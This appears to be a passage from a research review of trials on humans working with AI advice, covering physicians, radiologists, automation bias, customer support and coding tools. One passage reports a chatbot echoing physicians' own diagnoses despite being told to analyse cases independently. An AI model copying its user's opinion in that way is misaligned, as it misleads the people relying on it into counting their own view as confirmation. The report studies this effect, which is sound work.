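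Physicians with GPT-4 took almost two minutes longer per case. They earned about 3.2 points per minute, compared with 3.1 for physicians without it, so there was almost no gain when measured by output per hour. They also wrote longer answers, which the marking scheme favoured because it gave credit for correct statements and deducted nothing for wrong ones. Adjusting for length cuts the gain to 3.7 points. Graders judged that about 8% of answers in each group could cause severe harm, so the extra points came with no obvious increase in danger.

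### AI before or after the doctor's own view

Doctors who make poor use of good AI answers might do better if the answers were presented in a better way. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this between December 2024 and January 2025 with 70 physicians and the same six cases as in the first Goh trial. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and comment on where they disagreed. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then consulted the AI and could revise.

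Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%. The 75% baseline is the second group's score before they consulted the AI. Their gain is harder to interpret because they also had more time and a second look at the case, so some of them might have improved their answers without AI. The first group does not have this problem, since the researchers compared it with physicians who had not yet used AI.

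For each trial, the table shows the share of the gap between unaided doctors and AI that doctors closed when they used the AI. This share is the weight *w* in the earlier model of office work.

| Trial | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Goh trial, diagnosis | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Second Goh trial, treatment and testing | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 91% |
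| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |

These shares are rough estimates. In the first Goh trial, the true share could be anywhere from below zero to about half. In their abstract, Everett and colleagues also give the AI's own score as 90%, which would lower both of their shares. Still, the trials suggest the same family of model can add very different amounts depending on the task and how doctors use it.

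Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to the design of their tool, because GPT-4's own score had hardly changed. But their physicians had more experience with AI, and no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Comparing the two trials therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better design and how much from a year of practice.

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI first and seeing it second could be due to chance, but physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right on these cases, so any arrangement that led physicians to follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Physicians might also follow wrong advice more closely when they see it first, so the higher score does not show that this order is safer. Researchers can test for this by planting errors in the AI's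 advice. Even in this trial, consulting the AI second lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without predictions from an image-reading AI model, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the predictions did not.

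The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

An invented example shows how the mistakes combine. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that triples those odds. The AI's analysis of the same image, which already accounts for the shadow, multiplies the original odds by six. The correct odds are therefore 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the radiologist treats the two readings as independent, the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 6, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

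If the radiologist also gives the AI too little weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of six instead of six, the probability comes out at 45%. This is close to the correct 40% because the two mistakes nearly cancel. They don't cancel when the AI disagrees. If its analysis divides the original odds by six, the correct probability is about 2%, but the radiologist arrives at 12%. The mistakes therefore do the most damage when the AI could correct the radiologist.

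Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to have either a radiologist or the AI read a case alone than to have a radiologist read it with AI help.

A chatbot can make double counting worse, because it may copy the physician's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues checked how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already seen the physician's answers. The AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice.

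### Time spent on notes

Tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes are meant to save time, which hospital software can log. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomized trial of two commercial tools with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. Compared with usual care, logged time in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX, and only the Nabla result was clearly different from zero. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, it cut time by very roughly 30% in the visits where physicians used it. Physicians' own reports of these savings are unreliable. In a separate study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but those who reported a saving were no more likely to show one in the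 logs. Microsoft has advertised that DAX saves an average of five minutes per consultation, but two non-randomized studies that Lobentanzer cites, one of DAX and one of a similar tool, logged savings of less than one minute per patient or note.

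## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

In trials where the AI is usually right, like the one by Everett and colleagues, researchers rarely see what people do when it is wrong. To see this more often, they can plant errors in the AI's advice and record whether people catch them.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite evidence that should have led the person to reject it. Early research on it came largely from aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that divides the bias into two forms. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

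Skitka measured both in an experiment described in *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The table shows how many events students handled correctly on average. For wrong instructions, the score of 6.0 without the aid is derived from Skitka's totals, and it is a full score because students without the aid could not be misled by it.

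| | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made students much worse on the 12 events where it failed, but it made them somewhat better on the other 88, which was enough to raise their overall score. That score was almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone, so there was augmentation but almost no synergy.

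### Why people follow a faulty aid

Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain these errors. The experimenters had told students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On average, students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Inattention is one likely cause, because following the target took constant effort and the aid gave students a reason to stop watching the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for spotting events made more errors of both kinds. However, any attention that students saved by using the aid didn't help them follow the target better than the others, and they found the experiment just as hard.

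Another proposed cause is trust learned from experience. Each correct prompt is evidence that the next one will be correct too, and someone who checks 16 instructions in a row will, on average, find only one that is wrong. The third proposed cause is the effort of checking. Reading a gauge takes a moment, whereas checking a diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers this as an untested hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors more reliably with mammograms, where they can quickly inspect a marked spot, than with open-ended diagnosis. Skitka's students could check the instructions very easily and still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones, so making checks easy is probably not enough.

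Wrong advice may mislead people about as much when they think it comes from a human as when they think it comes from an AI. The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

### Physicians given wrong advice from GPT-4o

Qazi and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A randomly chosen half could consult GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three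 of the six cases. Everyone could also use conventional medical resources. Looking at the AI's advice was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes a marking scheme similar to the one in the first Goh trial. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

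These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups had good advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, physicians must have scored about 62% on the flawed cases, 23 points lower than with correct advice. If the errors also did not affect physicians who never consulted the AI, the drop among those who did was closer to 33 points.

The comparison group had error-free AI advice, so the trial measures how much harm wrong advice does compared with correct advice. It can't show whether either group did better or worse than physicians without AI would have. The table gives three hypothetical scores for unaided physicians, all of which fit the results equally well.

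| Assumed score without AI | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 23 points | none |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 85% | none | 23 points |

In the first row, wrong advice from the AI does no harm, and in the last, correct advice does no good. Other trials don't settle which row is closest to the truth. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored about 10 points higher with AI, as in the middle row, while those in the first Goh trial scored only two points higher. Those trials used different physicians and cases, so neither result can replace the missing group's.

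All the physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the experiment similarly can't show whether the training made errors rarer, only that it did not prevent them. Just three cases had flawed advice, and a different three errors, more obvious or more subtle, could have produced a quite different loss.

### False marks and missed cancers in medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI system. They made the first 10 ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

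| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, this experiment compares wrong advice with right advice. The radiologists also knew that their ratings would not affect any patient.

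False AI marks swayed experienced readers less than inexperienced ones in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at the same 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which wrongly flagged harmless features. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

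The readings without AI matter because people also make mistakes on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, though some trainees might have given that answer anyway. If applied to the brain scans, this rule would count every suspicious rating on a falsely marked scan as automation bias, which is 23 of 30 readings by inexperienced readers and 11 of 30 by very experienced ones. But inexperienced readers had already found 11 of the 30 suspicious without AI, so the marks added only 12, and they added none for the very experienced readers.

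Both studies tested wrong prompts. For problems the AI missed, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is stronger evidence of harm than the other mammography result because it compares readings with AI to readings without it. But the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than readers would normally meet, and ten readers is a small sample.

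### When outcomes contradict the AI

In all of these experiments, people had to spot an error in a single case. A doctor who uses the same tool for months could also notice that its predictions keep failing. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way, using an invented disease and drug. An "AI" gave meaningless labels to 60 patients, marking half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

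In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment, 118 other physicians decided whether to give patients a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

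The physicians' own choices made the labels harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared overall recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. A typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to learn much from.

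That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where both groups of patients recovered equally often. But physicians saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment, compared with only about 8 other patients. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when treatment and recovery are both frequent, they create an illusion that the treatment works.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiments were artificial. Physicians had no medical history or test results, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so many may reasonably have assumed it had. The researchers recruited them online and relied on their own statements that they were doctors. The experiments also had no group without labels, so part of the belief in the useless drug may have nothing to do with AI. These limitations are less likely to explain the difference between the two labels, and an earlier study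 found the same pattern in the general public.

### Similar evidence from office work and code

The brand problem that Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed to mislead GPT-4 works much like a planted-error study. Their experiment also had a group without AI, which Qazi and colleagues' study lacked, so the 19-point fall in accuracy is relative to people working unaided.

For programming, the closest evidence concerns AI that reviews code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews changed where the programmers looked. The programmers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. This resembles the attention problem behind omission errors, though there is no sign that the reviews made programmers catch fewer serious bugs. *Who Pays the Review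 Cost?* (2026), which surveyed people who review AI-written code, calls for controlled studies of automation bias among them. Its own evidence is what reviewers said about their judgements, which is a poor guide to automation bias because people can follow an aid they distrust, as Skitka's students did when they rated the aid as less reliable than it was.

### Good advice that people reject

People also reject advice they should have taken. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. In the first trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, though the trial didn't test this. Radiologists' tendency to give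 AI predictions too little weight is also consistent with algorithmic aversion.

An experiment that reports only how people handle wrong advice can make ignoring the AI look like good judgement, because someone who ignores it completely will never fall for a planted error. The results from Dratsch and colleagues show why experiments also need to report how often people accept correct advice. Even when the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a different rating about a fifth of the time. By the reliance formula, the most experienced group would improve on an AI's ratings only if the AI was less than about 72% accurate, and the least experienced only if it was less than about 49% accurate. But the formula counts every disagreement as equally serious, and some neighbouring BI-RADS categories lead to the same treatment.

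### Remedies

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who again faced six missed events and six wrong instructions. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told during training that they must check each one. None of these measures clearly reduced either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to students in advance reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. Students may have learned from the explanation to question prompts, which would not help them notice a missed event because it comes with no prompt.

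The failure of pairs suggests that adding a second reviewer may not fix oversight, but the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and both students were watching the same aid. Two reviewers who check the work separately might do better.

A more recent proposal is to tell people how far to trust the AI. One trial with ChatGPT-5.1 is designed to test this on physicians, who again judge six cases. One group learns the model's general accuracy beforehand and sees a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, while the other gets the recommendations alone. Knowing that a model is right 90% of the time can correct a general tendency to trust it too much, but it doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. A confidence signal can, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong.

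Such a signal is awkward to test with planted errors, because a model's confidence in its original answer has no natural connection to a mistake that a researcher inserts afterwards. If researchers mark the planted errors as doubtful, they learn whether physicians heed a warning, but not whether a real model's confidence would have been low on those errors. Any remedy can also stop people from following wrong advice by making them suspicious of all advice, so a fair test has to include correct advice and measure how much of it people reject.

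### How the share of planted errors shapes the result

Qazi and colleagues made half of one group's advice wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Such high error rates give a small experiment enough answers on flawed cases to measure the effect of wrong advice. In the Qazi study, the 22 physicians with flawed advice gave 132 answers, 66 of them on flawed cases. With an error rate of one in a hundred, only one or two of those answers would have been on a flawed case.

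A drawback of planting errors is that the average result depends heavily on how often the researchers make the aid fail. In Skitka's first experiment, having the aid raised the chance of a correct response by 12.7 percentage points when the aid was right and lowered it by 51.6 points when it failed. If those two effects stayed the same at other failure rates, the overall effect would vary roughly as follows.

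| Share of events on which the aid fails | Change in correct responses per 100 events |
|---|---|
| 1% | +12.1 |
| 12% (the actual share) | +5.0 |
| 20% | about zero |
| 50% | −19.4 |

The same students with the same habits would appear to benefit from the aid in one experiment and be badly misled by it in another, depending on how much of the advice was wrong. A manager deciding whether to introduce a tool therefore can't use the average from a trial in which half the advice was wrong. The separate effects of right and wrong advice are more useful, because the manager can weight them by the tool's real error rate.

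Even those effects probably won't stay the same, since people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But even if people caught none of the errors of a tool that fails once in 100 cases, only one error per 100 would go uncaught, compared with about six in Skitka's experiment, where students caught nearly half. People can therefore be less vigilant and still make fewer mistakes overall, although a single rare mistake may matter a great deal if it is a missed cancer.

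A high share of errors can also change how people behave during the experiment. A physician who notices two absurd recommendations in the first three cases may distrust the rest, which would raise the correction rate and lower the keep rate. Similarly, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

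Finally, planted errors may differ from real ones. Real AI errors may cluster in difficult or unusual cases, where an unaided person might fail too, whereas a researcher can plant an error in a case that most people would get right alone. Such an error is easier to catch, but anyone who follows it probably gets wrong a case they would otherwise have got right. Skitka's students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that it missed, so students with the aid would probably have avoided almost all of their omission errors without it. If unaided people would have noticed only half of those events, the aid could have lowered detection by at most 50 percentage points.

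## Rollouts in customer support

Customer support is a good place to measure the effects of AI in daily use, where nobody has planted errors in its advice. Agents handle many similar requests, software logs when each chat starts and ends, and companies already track whether agents solve the problem. At the firm Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, each chat went to whichever agent was free, so no agent could look more productive by getting easier questions.

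### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

The firm sells business software, and its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The average chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021, and 1,636 of those agents received the assistant. Subcontractors did not consistently record whether agents had solved the problem, so the main result, on issues resolved per hour, uses data from only about 2,160 agents.

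The developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats handled by top-performing agents and trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents followed about 38% of its suggestions.

Weaker agents gained most, as would be expected if the assistant passes on the habits of the best agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth and agents with more than a year's experience resolved about as many as before. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. In the 2023 working paper, the gains were 14% on average and 34%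 for novice and low-skilled agents, slightly different from the published figures.

The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of them and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The agents also followed more of its suggestions over time. This could eventually hurt everybody, because the developers use top agents' chats to train later versions.

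The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common ones. Agents already knew how to deal with common problems, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

### How a staggered rollout isolates the effect

Suppose one agent gets the assistant in November and another gets it in January. Between October and December, the first goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved issues per hour and the second from 1.8 to 2.0. Without AI, the first agent would probably have improved by 0.2 as the second did, so the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 issues per hour. The first agent's higher starting rate doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares changes.

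With thousands of agents and many start dates, researchers make all these comparisons at once with a regression:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,AI_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of issues agent *i* resolves per hour in month *t*. α accounts for each agent's usual rate, and δ for anything that affects all agents in a given month, such as tax season. *AI* is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the effect of having it, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also account for each agent's months of experience. Their β is 0.30 issues per hour, or 15% of the average before the assistant was introduced.

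This works only if the agents who got the assistant would otherwise have changed as much as those still waiting. It would fail if managers picked agents who were about to improve, or if another change, such as better training, reached the same agents at the same time. It would also fail if waiting agents copied phrases from colleagues who had the assistant, which would make the measured gain too small.

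One of the study's secondary results is an example of this problem. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. But in that comparison, chats had already become about two minutes shorter before the assistant arrived, and three or four minutes shorter among the agents who later followed its suggestions most closely. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be a trend that had started earlier.

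A subtler problem arises when the effect grows over time. Once the second agent gets the assistant in January, the regression also uses the first agent as a comparison for the second. If the first is still improving because of the assistant, the second agent's gain looks too small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried four newer methods that avoid such comparisons, along with two other checks.

| Method | Extra issues resolved per hour | As a share of the earlier average |
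|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.30 | 15% |
| Four newer methods | 0.22 to 0.58 | 11% to 29% |
| Using the date the agent's team first got the assistant | 0.55 | 28% |
| Agents from a small randomized pilot | 0.20 | 10% |

Using the team's date guards against managers giving the assistant to their strongest agents first. The pilot would have been the cleanest test if the researchers had known which agents were in its control group. Because they didn't, they compared 22 pilot agents with everyone who didn't yet have the assistant. Every method shows a gain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as similar, but the largest estimate is almost three times the smallest. The choice of method therefore matters more than the main regression's confidence interval (about 12% to 19%) suggests.

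### What "resolved per hour" can hide

A chat can end without solving the problem. If an agent closes ten chats an hour and four of the customers come back, the agent has solved about six problems. Another agent who closes eight and has one customer come back has solved seven. A firm that counts closed chats would rate the first agent higher and count the four return visits as extra output.

The software firm partly avoided this error. Its algorithm used the text of each chat and the customer's later contacts with the firm to judge whether the chat had resolved the issue. By this measure, the share of chats that resolved the issue rose by 1.3 percentage points with the assistant, which could be due to chance. The records don't show how often agents transferred customers, but customers' requests for a manager fell by about a quarter.

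To measure satisfaction, the firm surveyed customers and subtracted the percentage who would not recommend the agent from the percentage who would. This score stayed at about 80, and the data rule out a change of much more than one point. But the tone of customers' messages became more positive by half a standard deviation, so a study that measured only tone would have reported a large improvement in customers' experience.

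### A randomized trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured repeat contacts directly. In January and February 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave a random half of 5,940 support agents an assistant built on its Qwen language models. The agents dealt with returns, refunds and late deliveries. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

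Agents used the drafts in only about a fifth of chats, so the researchers estimated both the effect of having access to them and the effect of using them, as in the company trials of Copilot.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Average customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
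| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Share of customers back within three days with the same problem | no clear change | no clear change |

About 38% of customers came back within three days whether or not the agent had the AI assistant. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer, and the assistant did not change those rules. It could help an agent explain a refusal more quickly and politely, but the customer still wouldn't get a refund.

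The saving in time is far smaller than the 8.5% at the software firm, probably because the assistant helped with only a small part of the job. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even eliminating that step would have shortened the chat by only 8%. Agents also had to wait for sellers or other systems to approve a solution, and those without AI could already search a library of prepared replies. Experience can't explain the difference, because everyone in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year, and such agents gained most at the software firm.

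The top fifth of agents again did worse with AI. Their average rating fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers contacted support again. These agents used the assistant least, so overreliance is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents divided their attention between simultaneous chats, since they took longer to return to each customer. The evidence for this is only suggestive.

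The differences in gains between strong and weak agents may also be exaggerated. For the bottom fifth, the estimates imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise ratings by 2.1 points on a five-point scale, which is hard to believe for a tool that drafts opening messages. The researchers sorted agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, so luck could exaggerate the differences, as it probably did for BCG's consultants. Comparing agents with control agents from the same fifth should prevent this, but gains this large suggest that it may not have done so completely.

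### Seven uses of AI at one retailer

Differences between firms make it hard to tell why the assistant saved more time at one than at the other. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying seven uses of AI at a single online retailer, all built by the same technical team. The retailer ran randomized experiments on them between September 2023 and June 2024, and the researchers could measure sales for five of the seven uses. The intervals in the table are based on the paper's standard errors.

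| Use of AI | What the control group got | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% | 0.5% to 3.8% |
| Personalised phone notifications | Mostly standard messages by staff | +1.6% | −5% to +8% |
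| Rewriting titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12% to +3% |

For the other two, the retailer supplied only its own estimates and did not say whether they could be due to chance. It estimated that AI agents that contested disputed card payments won 15% more often, and that live translation for support agents raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

Much of the apparently wide variation in the effects on sales could be noise. An increase of 2% lies inside every interval except the chatbot's, so the other four uses might all have had the same modest effect. The AI-written advert titles did get fewer views and clicks, though. Fang and colleagues think the model left out words that shoppers search for, because nobody had trained it on adverts.

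The chatbot stands out partly because its customers would otherwise have had no help, since the retailer kept its human agents for people who had already bought something. Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents, and the two performed about equally well. A combination in which the chatbot passed customers to a human when necessary raised sales by 25% compared with no service and by 11.5% compared with human agents alone, although the second result is only weakly significant. The measured benefit of AI in this one job is therefore 16% when the chatbot replaces no service, roughly zero when it replaces human agents, and 11.5% when it replaces them but can still pass customers to a human.

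These comparisons also come close to the complete design of person alone, AI alone and team. If the groups of customers were similar, sales were about 7% higher with the combination than with the chatbot alone (1.25 divided by 1.163), which would be synergy. Humans took over some conversations instead of checking the AI's answers, so the result is better evidence for handing difficult cases to humans than for having them review every reply.

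Fang and colleagues found no sign that the higher sales came from the chatbot talking people into bad purchases. Customers who had used it did not return more of what they bought, and their reviews were, if anything, slightly better.

### What company announcements can show

Companies that let AI answer customers rarely publish a comparison this careful. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), an article on a Polish telecoms site, reports that the payments company Klarna introduced AI in customer service and cut hundreds of jobs, then found it still needed experts for complicated cases. The headline puts the number of dismissals at 700, but companies can base such figures on people they dismissed, contractors they stopped using, or agents they would have needed to do the AI's share of the work.

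An announcement can show that a company trusts AI with real customers and roughly how many chats it handles. It usually can't show how well the AI does compared with people, because the AI tends to get the easier questions. Suppose people take 5 minutes over an easy chat and 20 over a hard one, and 70% of chats are easy, so the average is 9.5 minutes. The company then gives all the easy chats to an AI that also takes 5 minutes over each. It can truthfully announce that the AI takes 5 minutes per chat while its human agents take 20, or that the AI takes just over half the old average, even though the AI is no faster than people were on the same chats.

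Independent tests can also produce considerably different figures from a company's own. Lobentanzer gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, while outside researchers measured 0.63 at a large hospital system.

A company's decision to bring people back is equally hard to interpret. Klarna's need for experts fits the retailer's finding that a chatbot works better with human backup. But a company might bring people back because the AI made mistakes, customers disliked it, or the remaining cases were always going to need a person. To distinguish these reasons, the company would have to randomly assign similar customers to the AI, a person, or both, and count how many came back with the same problem.

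## What company and public records show about output and pay

Few companies run randomized experiments, but they do keep records of pay and software use, and many programmers work in public. These records cover far more people than a trial can, and sometimes track the work until it reaches users. But nobody assigned the AI at random, so researchers have to work out which changes it caused.

### From lines of code to finished software

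Demirer and colleagues combined public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's confidential records of who used its AI tools. Their data cover more than 100,000 programmers and three generations of tools. The first, Copilot's autocomplete, dates from 2022. Agents that edit code while the programmer watches, such as Claude Code, arrived in early 2025. Autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request, followed within months. Claude Code's best models during the study ranged from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5.

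The table shows how much each measure of output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after programmers adopted a tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and "projects" means the number of projects a programmer worked on.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
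| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

Someone could use the last column to claim, from the same study, either that AI multiplies programmers' output by 17 or that it raises output by 30%.

The last column also needs care because it adds effects measured on different people. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The figure for releases includes no effect from autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves.

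The averaging method matters almost as much as the choice of measure. Demirer and colleagues average the percentage changes of individual programmers. If one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%.

The least active programmers gained the most proportionally. Agents working alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of users and by 62% in the most active quarter, who write most of the code. Weighting each quarter's percentage gain by its usual number of commits gives a rough estimate of the change in total commits.

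| Tool | Average of individual changes | Most active quarter | Rough change in total commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +36% | +21% | +23% |
| Agents working alongside | +109% | +62% | +70% |
| Autonomous agents | +34% | +7% | +11% |

The average individual change is the better guide to what a typical user gained. The last column shows how much more code the whole group produced.

### Matching adopters with programmers from a year earlier

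Suppose a programmer starts using Claude Code in June 2025. The researchers match them with someone who made about as many commits in the spring of 2024 and opened a pull request on the same date in June 2024. If the Claude Code user goes from 4 commits a week to 9 (up 125%) and the match goes from 4 to 4.4 (up 10%), the estimated effect is the difference, 115 percentage points.

Using the same time of year cancels out holidays and other seasonal patterns. Going back a year avoids hidden AI use, and it also avoids comparing adopters with programmers who still hadn't adopted a coding agent by 2025. Those programmers may have been losing interest in programming, which would make the tools look too good. However, anything else that changed between the two years counts as an effect of AI. The staggered rollout in customer support didn't have this weakness, because support staff with and without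 the assistant worked in the same months.

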